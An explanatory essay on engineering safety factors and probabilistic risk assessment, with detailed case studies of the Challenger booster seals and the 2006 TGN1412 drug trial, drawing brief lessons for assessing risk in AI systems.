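# Safety margins for technologies whose risks are poorly understood, and their use in AI

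## Risk, uncertainty and the safety margin

A safety margin is the gap that engineers keep between the conditions they expect and the point at which a structure, machine or treatment fails. Builders have used such margins since antiquity, long before anyone could calculate the chance of a collapse. Since the 1970s, the use of probabilistic risk assessment has also spread. Engineers using this method estimate how likely accidents are from the chains of failures that would cause them, so that designers can focus on the greatest dangers. The two approaches often agree, but when they don't, someone has to decide how far to trust the estimate. That decision is hardest for a technology with little or no record of failure, which was once true of nuclear reactors and genetic engineering and is now true of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

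### The ship and its lifeboats

In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) illustrates the conflict with a shipbuilder who brings a naval engineer convincing plans for an unsinkable ship. In a probabilistic risk assessment, the estimated chance of sinking is close to zero. According to a risk-benefit analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. By this reasoning, the ship should carry no lifeboats, because the same money could save far more people elsewhere.

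Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong, and if they are, the outcome may be disastrous. The figure of 1,000 million dollars per life saved depends on the estimated probability of sinking. If the ship is a thousand times more likely to sink than the analysts found, each life saved costs one million dollars, and the lifeboats are worth the money. People believed the *Titanic*, for example, was unsinkable because its hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. It sailed with lifeboats for about half of those on board, and some 1,500 people died when it sank in April 1912.

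The argument needs a limit, because anyone can defend any precaution by saying that the calculations against it may be wrong. The argument supports lifeboats well because they cost little compared with the ship, they help no matter what holed the hull, and without them a sinking in open water kills nearly everyone. It gives much less support to an expensive safeguard against a single imagined cause. Hansson accepts that reserves have drawbacks. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* gives the example of a tree in a forest, where a thick stem helps it withstand storms but it may lose the competition for light to taller, thinner neighbours.

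Risk-benefit analysis measures a danger by its expectation value, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Hansson (2005) also criticizes this approach on moral grounds, pointing out that weighing harms in this way is controversial in itself. This objection would hold even if every probability were correct, whereas the lifeboat argument concerns cases where the probabilities are wrong.

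### Two kinds of ignorance

Decision theorists distinguish risk from uncertainty by how much the decision-maker knows. People decide under *risk* when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities well enough to calculate with, as gamblers do at a roulette table. They decide under *uncertainty* when they do not know the probabilities that well, or do not even know what the outcomes could be. Hansson gives the example of choosing between two dinner parties. He argues that, strictly speaking, only idealised dice, coins and roulette wheels give clean cases of risk, so engineers who treat a real decision as one under risk are choosing to simplify it.

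The simplification often does little harm. A manufacturer with long experience of a valve has a decent estimate of the next one's failure rate, though that rate may not hold in a new setting. But drivers whose cars had better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and nobody could have put a meaningful probability on that response before the cars were on the road. Hansson says much the same about failures in new materials and complex new software, and about types of failure that no one has yet thought of.

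Some engineers take the Bayesian view that a probability is a degree of belief, so any ignorance can be given a number. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, grants that Bayesian methods should in principle account for all the uncertainties in a structure, but observes that present practice still adds other protections, such as design for robustness. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, report that after more than fifty years of using failure probabilities, engineers still argue over whether these are observable frequencies or states of belief. The dispute matters for new technologies because a designer's belief about an unforeseen way of failing can be coherent, and usable in calculations, even when no one has measured anything that could check it.

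### Factors, margins and what they are for

A *safety factor* is the load a thing can bear divided by the load its designers expect it to bear. Suppose engineers expect a bridge to carry at most 500 tonnes. With a safety factor of 2, they design it to bear 1,000 tonnes. A *safety margin*, in the strict sense, is the difference between the two figures, here 500 tonnes. If heavier lorries later raise the maximum load to 700 tonnes, the factor drops to about 1.4 and the margin to 300 tonnes. Air traffic controllers use a margin in this sense when they keep a minimum distance between aircraft. People also use the term more loosely for reserves of any kind.

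Numerical safety factors are fairly recent. The *Oxford English Dictionary* traces the term to an 1858 book by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. Modern building codes usually split the factor into parts. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell describe the simplest version, in which engineers multiply the load by one number, divide the strength by another, and accept the design if the increased load is no greater than the reduced strength. Factors of 1.6 for the load and 1.25 for the strength combine to give a factor of 2. The load and strength values are often cautious even before these factors are applied. A typical calculation uses a load that real loads exceed only 5% of the time and a strength that 95% of specimens exceed.

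Standard accounts of structural mechanics, as Hansson summarises them, give the safety factor five jobs. It is there to compensate for:

1. higher loads than the designers foresaw;
2. worse material than they foresaw;
3. an imperfect theory of how the thing fails;
4. failure mechanisms that may exist and that nobody knows of;
5. human error, for instance in the design.

Loads and materials vary, and engineers can measure the variation. They can weigh lorries and break steel bars, plot the results and read off how often a load exceeds a given value. To that extent, the first two items on the list are matters of risk. Imperfect theory, unknown mechanisms and human error, however, are faults in the knowledge that the calculation uses. An engineer can't find out how likely the buckling formula is to be wrong by breaking more steel bars. Hansson doubts that a calculation could ever be accurately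 adjusted for the possibility that it is wrong, as the calculation for the Castle Bravo bomb test was in 1954.

A safety factor of 2 covers something the designers missed only if it acts through the same quantity the factor applies to. Engineers use one factor against plastic deformation, in which metal bends and stays bent, and another against fatigue, in which a crack grows under many repeated small loads. A bridge with a large margin against the heaviest lorry may have hardly any against thirty years of ordinary lorries. The margin helps against an unknown mechanism only if extra strength happens to slow that mechanism down.

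### The unmeasured tails

Even for loads and materials, tests rarely capture the extreme cases on which safety depends. Tests on a batch of components give a distribution, a curve showing how often each strength occurs. Most specimens fall near the middle, but failures in service happen mostly when an unusually weak component meets an unusually high load. Structural designers generally aim for a failure probability of about one in a million, and a laboratory that breaks a hundred specimens has no direct evidence about events that rare. It has to choose a mathematical curve that fits the middle of the distribution and extend it to the extremes.

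Several curves will usually fit the data. Hansson gives the example of the gamma and lognormal distributions, two standard formulas that often cannot be told apart because test data on materials are too sparse. *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making* (Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell, 1979) named this arbitrariness as one of the obstacles to probabilistic design, and found it most severe where information is scarce and the required reliability is high. An example shows how much the choice of curve can matter. If a component has an average strength of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the load is 50, the safety factor based on average strength is 2. Four common curves with that average and standard deviation give the following chances of failure.

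| Assumed curve | Strength below 90 | Strength below 50 (failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 15.3% | 1 in 7,600 |
| Gaussian (bell curve) | 15.9% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Gamma | 15.8% | 1 in 3 billion |
| Lognormal | 15.7% | 1 in 380 billion |

The four curves are almost the same in the middle, but in the tail the highest chance of failure is about fifty million times the lowest. The same ambiguity occurs in real data. *Flexural Strength and Clinical Classification of Different Layers in 4/5Y-PSZ Zirconia Materials* reports tests of dental ceramics in which the breaking strengths fitted both a Gaussian and a Weibull curve.

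Physics can sometimes be used to estimate the probability of failures too rare to measure in tests. In *Mechanistic Modeling of Strength Distribution of Quasibrittle Structures*, Le and Bažant start from how cracks form at the scale of atoms and work upwards to materials such as concrete and ceramics. They conclude that the strength of a small piece follows a bell curve down to a probability of roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and a Weibull tail below that. An ordinary test series would show only the bell curve. But a large structure behaves like a chain, which fails when its weakest link breaks. If a single piece has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking at a certain stress, a structure of 2,000 such pieces under that stress has about an 18% chance of failing. Whether a dam fails can therefore depend on the part of the curve that ordinary tests don't reach. Le and Bažant apply the model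 to the Malpasset arch dam in France, which failed in 1959 when its reservoir filled completely for the first time.

A safety factor does not remove this ignorance. The factor in the table is 2 in every row, and someone who knew only the average and the spread could not tell which row was true. But engineers can apply a factor without knowing this, and then revise it with experience. The civil engineer T. V. Galambos writes that safety factors evolved from past successes and failures as well as from research. That history is good support for the factor used on a new steel bridge, because a great many steel bridges came before it. The first of a new kind of machine has no such history, and a factor carried over from an older technology has lost much of what justified it. Even a long history provides limited evidence. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that engineers generally do not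 know how much reserve strength their structures have, because most structures never collapse.

### Four practices of safe design

Extra strength is only one way to prepare for the unexpected. Hansson identifies four practices common to many branches of engineering, which differ in how much the designer must know for them to work.

*Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of guarding against it. For example, a builder uses fireproof material instead of carefully controlling the temperature around a flammable one, and a chemist runs a reaction at low pressure so that it doesn't need a strong vessel. The designer has to know that the hazard exists, but not how often it would cause an accident.

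*Safety factors* require more. Somebody must have identified the load, the strength and the way of failing that connects them.

*Self-shutdown*, which Hansson calls negative feedback, brings a system to a safe state when a part fails or the operator loses control. A safety valve lets steam out of a boiler before the pressure bursts it. A dead man's handle stops the train if the driver falls asleep. The device only has to detect a sign of trouble, such as high pressure or a released handle, not its cause. Self-shutdown also requires a safe state that the system can reach. A train can stop safely, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely shut down its engines.

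*Multiple independent barriers* are arranged in sequence, each meant to work if the ones before it fail. The Swedish plan for nuclear waste puts the waste in a copper canister, surrounds the canister with bentonite clay, and buries both in deep rock chosen to slow any leak towards the surface. Hansson remarks that the full series would be unnecessary by the usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment. It is justified because the copper may fail for a reason nobody included in the calculations, and the clay will then still be there. This protection depends on the barriers being independent, and a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several barriers at once, removes it. On a ship, the watertight hull is an early barrier and the lifeboats are a late one. Hansson uses the *Titanic* to warn against cutting back on lifeboats because the hull has improved.

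In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Safety reserves include both safety factors and safety margins. "Safe fail" means that a system stays safe when it fails at its task, and procedural safeguards are steps people take in addition to what the designer builds. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) looks for a counterpart to each group in software that learns from data. For inherently safe design, it suggests using models that people can interpret and excluding inputs that have no causal link to the outcome.

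### The case for calculating

A serious objection to safety factors is that they do not measure how safe a thing is. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, an article of 1961, put this in its most radical form. Strength and load both vary, so their ratio varies too, and a single value of it has no engineering significance beyond marking where the distribution lies. The article concluded that the failure probability is the only rational measure of safety. The component in the table shows how equal factors can hide very unequal dangers. On the bell curve, a factor of 2 gives one failure in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation doubles to 20 and the factor stays at 2, the chance of failure becomes one in 160. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) finds that design by safety factor typically wastes material, and that badly chosen factors can also produce unreliable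 designs.

*How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) describes probabilistic risk assessment as an answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Analysts start with the outcomes they want to avoid, such as the loss of a crew, and list the disturbances that could lead to each one. They then draw event trees, which follow a disturbance through the success or failure of each safety system, and fault trees, which break the failure of a system down into the failures of its parts. Each path through the trees is a scenario. The analysts estimate probabilities from past experience and expert judgment, then rank the scenarios by expected frequency.

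In the simplest case, the calculation is multiplication. If a cooling pump stops on average once in ten years, and each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in a hundred, all cooling is lost on average once in 100,000 years, provided the backups fail independently. A full assessment contains thousands of such sequences of failures.

In traditional safety analysis, practitioners assume a failure, check whether the consequences are acceptable, and add spare equipment or wider margins if they are not. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this "deterministic" analysis. It tests a limited set of severe accidents under pessimistic assumptions, and the result is pass or fail. A probabilistic assessment instead aims for realism, using best estimates throughout to produce a profile of the overall risk.

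The best evidence for the probabilistic method is the risks it has identified. Apostolakis reports an early assessment of the auxiliary power units on the Space Shuttle's orbiter. Engineers using a traditional qualitative method had identified 313 failure scenarios and listed 106 of them as critical. The quantitative assessment found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or the vehicle, and two of those were not on the critical list. A list of 20 scenarios also gives engineers a clearer place to start than a list of 106. At Tooele, where the US Army was building an incinerator for chemical munitions, the assessment showed that the largest danger to workers came from vapour that could collect and ignite in a furnace airlock, and the builders added a vent during construction.

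The method can also show that a margin is wasteful. Apostolakis writes that as an industry gains confidence in its assessments, it begins to accept findings that an existing requirement adds nothing to safety, or too little to justify the cost. Designers who rely on margins alone have no comparable way to find out that their margins are too large. Each margin looks prudent on its own, but it uses money and attention that are then unavailable elsewhere.

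Apostolakis acknowledges that such assessments have gaps. They deal poorly with mistakes that make an accident worse while it is in progress, and they do not model safety culture. Software faults and errors in design and manufacture are still left mostly to traditional testing. These gaps closely resemble the entries on Hansson's list that have no usable probabilities. Apostolakis replies to critics that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone assesses it, that independent experts must review the work, and that decisions should be "risk-informed, not risk-based", with the traditional requirements largely intact. He adds that experienced analysts grow more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower. Rob Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, objects that this defence relies on telling good assessments from bad ones, which is itself something of a black art.

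In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) compared what each approach aims at with what it can achieve, and judged the two complementary. Probabilistic assessment is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure, but in most applications it cannot deliver an objective probability of failure. Safety factors are indispensable against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. In practice, regulators had largely come to use both. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found both kinds of analysis in all five. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens, while operators estimate the likelihood and severity of many other hazards. Touzet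 and colleagues want the same mixture for AI, but concede that firm guarantees are hard to give for systems whose inner workings even their developers do not understand.

### Two questions for every margin

To judge whether a particular margin will hold, a designer has to ask what quantity it was measured in. A bridge may have a safety factor of 2 in tonnes, but tonnes are the wrong unit if the danger is a fatigue crack. *Longevity of System Functions in Biology and Biomimetics* warns that the equations and inputs behind the same term vary between fields, so readers must check exactly what someone has calculated. In toxicology, the quantity is a dose. Regulators have long set the acceptable daily intake for people at one hundredth of the highest dose that leaves animals unharmed. How much safety this provides depends on how harm varies with dose at very low levels, which *Safety Factors*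 notes is always unknown.

Safety margins also differ in what designers must know for them to hold. For the lifeboats, designers must know how many people are on board, that the boats will float and that the crew can launch them. They don't need to know what will sink the ship. For the bridge, they must know, among other things, the heaviest load, the strength of the steel and every way the steel can fail.

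## The Space Shuttle's booster seals

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart about 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Managers at NASA, the US space agency, knew that gas had damaged the seals in these joints on earlier flights, but believed the seals had enough safety margin for flights to continue. They also believed the chance of losing a shuttle was tiny.

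### What the seals were for

Each booster had a steel casing built from stacked segments. Two rubber O-rings ran round each joint between segments to keep the burning gas inside, and putty in front of them protected the rubber from the heat. The designers expected the gas at ignition to push the putty inwards, compressing the air behind it and forcing the first ring tightly into the gap. The second ring was there in case the first did not seal.

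In *The Cause of the Accident*, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the destruction of these seals in the right booster caused the disaster. Another chapter of its report, *An Accident Rooted in History*, traces the problem to 1977. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, pressurised a casing with water and found that the joints opened under load, although its analysis had predicted they would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable. Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause serious problems.

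By the end of 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the second ring might lose contact with the metal once the motor reached 40% of its maximum pressure. They reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA then waived its rule requiring a backup, and several managers continued to treat the second ring as a backup.

### Erosion before 1986

Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, the gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into one of them. This was the deepest erosion ever found in a joint between segments on a recovered booster, but nobody mentioned it at any of the readiness reviews for the third flight.

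Damage became common from February 1984, partly because of the leak test. Engineers pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed, and the air blew holes in the putty. At ignition, those holes focused the hot gas into jets. In the joint between the casing and the nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as engineers raised the test pressure from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch. They knew about this effect but used the higher pressures because, at lower ones, the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing.

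Two flights in 1985 gave stronger warnings. In January, on the coldest launch so far, the rings were at 53°F (12°C), and gas blew past the first ring in two joints between segments and heated a second ring. Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F, the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

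On a flight in April, the first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. It eroded by 0.171 inches, and the gas then eroded the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which required NASA to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. As the Commission recounts in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the case for flying. He also objected to setting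 a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. A senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. They reasoned that the first ring could stand three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show the motor was ready to fly, but that evening they found themselves trying and failing to prove it would fail. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the dispute. The joint was at about 31°F when *Challenger* took off.

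The managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, and found damage at both 53°F and 75°F. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, the comparison showed that damage was more common on colder flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been less than 0.5 per cent.

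### The safety factor of three

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, criticised the managers' reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. He explains that erosion on the cold flight of January 1985 had reached one third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut a full radius into it, so managers claimed a safety factor of three.

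Other comparisons, using figures from the Commission's report, give very different factors.

| Depth at which a damaged ring still sealed in a test | Erosion it is compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 inches | 0.053 inches, the deepest found between segments | 2.4 |
| 0.095 inches | 0.090 inches, the maximum Thiokol had calculated | 1.06 |
| 0.125 inches | 0.171 inches, the deepest found in a nozzle joint | 0.7 |

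Mulloy told the Commission that the first ratio was "two and a half". A questioner pointed out that the readiness reviews had relied on the second ratio, which left a margin of about 5%. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that the damage in the nozzle joint showed that the analysis of that joint was wrong, so the analysis of the joints between segments was suspect too. Mulloy answered that the nozzle ring had never been capable of sealing, and that a stronger leak test would catch any such ring in future. He testified that the calculated maximum applied only to a ring that sealed.

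Feynman rejected the whole calculation. A safety factor is meant to cover the unexpected, so if a bridge beam cracks under the load its designers expected, the design has failed, even when the crack goes only a third of the way through. The O-rings were not designed to erode, and Feynman wrote that erosion "was not something from which safety can be inferred." Nobody understood why the damage varied so much from joint to joint, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

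Thiokol's mathematical model did not fill this gap. It assumed that erosion was proportional to heat raised to the power 0.58, an exponent chosen to fit the data best. Even so, some data points were twice as high as the fitted curve and others half as high. Feynman concluded that this scatter alone made erosion twice as deep as predicted quite possible. Uncertainty about the strength of the gas jet made the prediction even less reliable.

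Stan Graves, chief engineer for the redesigned booster motor from 1995 to 2005, takes a more favourable view of one part of the managers' case. In *Creating a World Class Safety Culture*, Graves (2020) still treats erosion by jets as limited, because the heating stops once the gas has filled the space in front of the ring. If so, the ring did have more rubber than the jets could erode.

A greater danger than erosion was that the rubber rings might not move quickly enough to seal the joint. Tests after the accident showed that the putty could hold back the gas for about half a second at 75°F and 1.9 seconds at 20°F. The joint was opening during that delay, so the first ring could have lost its seat by the time the gas arrived. According to Graves, the second ring would then seal reliably down to 55°F, only sometimes between 30°F and 55°F, and never below 30°F. The managers had measured their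 reserve in inches of rubber, but even a ring with no erosion could leak if it moved too slowly. The second ring was also not an independent barrier, because the cold stiffened both rings and the opening of the joint moved the metal away from both.

### The estimates of risk

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

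The managers' number doesn't seem to have come from a calculation. Feynman quotes a 1985 NASA study which argued that, because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had instead counted past failures. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a mature design might achieve a failure rate of 1 in 50, and special care might bring this to just below 1 in 100.

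NASA had largely avoided probabilistic risk assessment since the Apollo programme. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, an early study had put the chance of a successful Moon landing and safe return below 5%, which strengthened the agency's preference for relying on good design. In 1983 an outside analyst, R. K. Weatherwax, used historical data to estimate the shuttle's risk at about 1 in 35.

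NASA later reassessed the risk of the early flights, using 30 years of experience. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk had hardly fallen over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) puts the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight, but a collectSPACE news report puts it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, including *Challenger*'s last.

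Before the accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The table gives the chance of such a record under each estimate.

| Estimated risk per flight | Source of the estimate | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 35 | Weatherwax, 1983 | 50% |
| 1 in 12 to 1 in 9 | NASA, in hindsight | 12% to 6% |

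Twenty-four successful flights were therefore very weak evidence for the managers' estimate over the engineers', although the two differed a thousandfold. That many successful flights did not even rule out a risk of 1 in 9 per flight.

The managers' figure was too low by a factor of roughly 10,000. A detailed probabilistic assessment would have been much closer, but still too optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what such an assessment would have found at the time.

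NASA adopted quantitative methods widely after the accident, but the problem continued. An unpublished analysis in 1998 put the risk at 1 in 234. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after insulating foam punctured its wing, a danger that engineers knew about but had underestimated. Benjamin and colleagues want designers to keep a margin between the risk they calculate and the risk they are willing to accept. To get a sense of how large that margin might be, they looked at 19 launch systems and found that about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% over the long run.

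### How a warning became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called the gradual acceptance of the damage the "normalization of deviance". As Graves summarises it, each time the joints performed worse, NASA and Thiokol accepted the result as the new normal. The erosion of 1981 surprised everyone, but by 1984 reviewers were citing it as a reason not to worry, because the new damage was shallower. After gas blew past the rings in January 1985, Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". NASA's system for tracking problems made this worse. It followed up only anomalies outside previous experience, so NASA could stop tracking a fault because it happened often.

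Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. He found that standards had also loosened for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as NASA would use the engine. When turbine blades began to crack, managers set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Later, some argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke.

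In defence of the engineers and managers, any new machine will behave in unexpected ways, and someone has to decide which surprises matter. NASA could not have stopped for every one. Graves counts 13 launches and two ground tests in 15 months, each with results to examine before the next. Thiokol's engineers had also been saying for four years that the joints were safe to fly, and had done little work on the effects of cold. Graves would have challenged their reasoning that night. Five of the six joints between segments on *Challenger* sealed despite the cold, and if the sixth had too, the flight would have been recorded as evidence that cold was harmless.

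This is a good reason not to blame the managers for every flight with some erosion, but it is a weaker defence of the last launch. By then NASA had seen a ring erode to nearly twice the calculated maximum, and Thiokol had measured how slowly cold rubber recovered. NASA could have followed the engineers' proposed limit of 53°F without knowing exactly how the joint worked, because the limit only meant staying within conditions the joint had survived. Even that limit was not very cautious, since the flight at 53°F had some of the worst damage. In the first call of the evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, though Mulloy worried that a fixed limit could delay the launch until April.

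Graves later devised a checklist for deciding when to fly with a known fault. Its questions include whether engineers understand the physics, whether they have established a worst case, and whether anything stops the damage from getting worse. A board may accept a gap but has to discuss it. In one case, pieces of nozzle insulation shifted during two ground tests, but both nozzles worked and the designers recommended no changes. Working through the checklist revealed that their models could not predict the movement, and managers ordered a redesign. The checklist helps only if the answers are sound, however, and in April 1985 Thiokol had claimed to understand the cause of the erosion, to know its worst case and to have adequate margins.

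The case suggests that a reserve counts as a safety margin only if engineers understand the process that uses it up, or can at least put a reliable limit on that process. A damaged part can still have such a margin. A turbine blade can run for some time between the first crack and the final break, and Feynman reports that the US aviation regulator was considering whether to count that time towards safety. It would do so only if engineers had analysed the crack's growth with known models, within a known range of experience and in thoroughly tested materials. The shuttle's main engines met none of these conditions. The limit on O-ring erosion had already failed in April 1985, nine months before *Challenger*'s last flight.

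## The 2006 TGN1412 drug trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Monkeys had stayed well on doses 500 times as large per kilogram of body weight. Within 16 hours all six men were critically ill. TeGenero, the German company that developed the drug, had calculated the starting dose from the usual animal data, using a much larger safety factor than regulators asked for.

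### From an animal dose to a human one

Nobody knows for certain how a new drug will act in people until someone takes it, so developers begin with animals. The US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) describes the usual method. Developers look for the highest dose that causes no significant increase in harmful effects compared with a control group. They convert this dose to a human equivalent, normally by scaling for body surface area, which gives a more cautious figure than scaling for weight. If they have tested several species, they use the one that gives the lowest human dose, unless they know that another resembles people more closely. Then they divide by a safety factor, generally at least 10, because people may be more sensitive than the animals or absorb the drug differently, and because some harms, such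 as severe headaches, are hard to detect in animals.

Toxicologists apply the same idea to chemicals in food and the environment. Their hundredfold factor is the product of two factors of 10. Clausen and Cantwell explain that one allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and the other for some people, such as pregnant women, being more sensitive than the rest. Regulators may add further factors if the studies were short or incomplete. Dourson and Stara (1983) cite an earlier defence of the hundredfold factor for food additives, which relied on differences such as those in body size and food requirements. A large enough factor will cover these differences because they are differences of degree.

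The customary safety factor of 10 may still be too small. Clausen and Cantwell describe a hypothetical chemical that blinds rats. An experiment puts the highest harmless dose for rats at 4 mg/kg, but the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 7.3. Other research suggests that people are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats, so the highest harmless dose for people could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 33 mg/kg. Dividing 4 by 10 gives 0.4 mg/kg, which the rule treats as safe even though the true limit may be lower. With less data the range would be wider, but the rule would still give 0.4 mg/kg.

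### TeGenero's calculation

*Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, which Sims prepared for a British industry taskforce after the trial, reconstructs how the dose was chosen. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg, equivalent to about 16 mg/kg in people. The standard safety factor of 10 would have allowed a first dose of 1.6 mg/kg, but TeGenero used a factor of 160 and chose 0.1 mg/kg. The men's dose per kilogram was 500 times lower than the monkeys'. A factor of about 3 came from the conversion between species, and the remaining factor of 160 was the safety margin.

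*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes monkey studies with doses from 5 to 50 mg/kg, all of which the animals tolerated well. The figure of 50 mg/kg was therefore only the highest dose TeGenero had tested, and the dose at which the drug began to do harm was still unknown. If the monkeys had been given ten times as much and stayed well, the same calculation would have allowed ten times the dose in people.

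### Six men in an hour

TGN1412 binds to CD28, a receptor on T cells, white blood cells that help control the immune response. To activate, a T cell normally needs a signal through its main receptor and a supporting signal through CD28, but TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone. In animals, it and similar antibodies had mostly stimulated regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system, and TeGenero hoped it would do the same in people.

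The company had considered the possibility of a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of the signalling molecules that cause inflammation. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the ethics committee received a letter on TeGenero's notepaper saying that the risk was low but could not be completely excluded. The committee did not object to the plan to dose eight volunteers within two hours, and the medical assessor at the UK medicines regulator did not question the intervals between doses.

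The infusions began at 8 a.m. and were given ten minutes apart. Six men received the drug, the last at 9 a.m., and two received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes the six men's reactions. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, and within 95 minutes all six had back pain. Their blood pressure then fell, and their temperatures reached around 40°C. After 12 hours, one man could not breathe adequately and was put on a ventilator. Doctors moved the other five to intensive care four hours later, as their lungs and kidneys deteriorated. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one lost his fingertips and toes, according to Fox News' *Drug that caused elephant man side effect makes comeback after 2006 disaster*.

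All six men had symptoms within 95 minutes, so waiting two hours after the first infusion would probably have spared the other five, without anyone needing to know what the drug would do.

### Why the monkeys stayed well

TeGenero relied on monkeys because their CD28 appeared to match the human receptor. After the trial, some researchers doubted this, and Attarwala repeats a report that part of the receptor differed by up to 4%. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* settled the question by sequencing the receptor's gene in 25 monkeys. The part outside the cell, where the drug attaches, was identical to the human version. TGN1412 also bound to monkey T cells about as well as to human ones, but the monkey cells did not respond.

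*Primate testing of TGN1412* (Pallardy and Hünig, 2010) discusses the most likely explanation for why the monkey tests did not predict the volunteers' reaction, which came from a British government laboratory. The cytokines in the volunteers probably came from effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to an infection they have met before. These cells carry CD28 in people but not in the cynomolgus monkeys that TeGenero used, so the drug could not act on them in the monkeys. This explanation may be incomplete. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, notes that TGN1412 activated cells only when the antibody's Fc region was also engaged, and suggests that researchers have underestimated this.

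A safety factor can correct for an animal that is less sensitive than a person. On this explanation, however, the monkeys could hardly suffer the harm at all, so their good health did not show what dose would start to harm people. Dividing their dose by 160 therefore gave a dose with no known relation to the dangerous one. The same doubt applies to any safety margin measured on a stand-in, including one based on AI tests used to estimate real-world danger.

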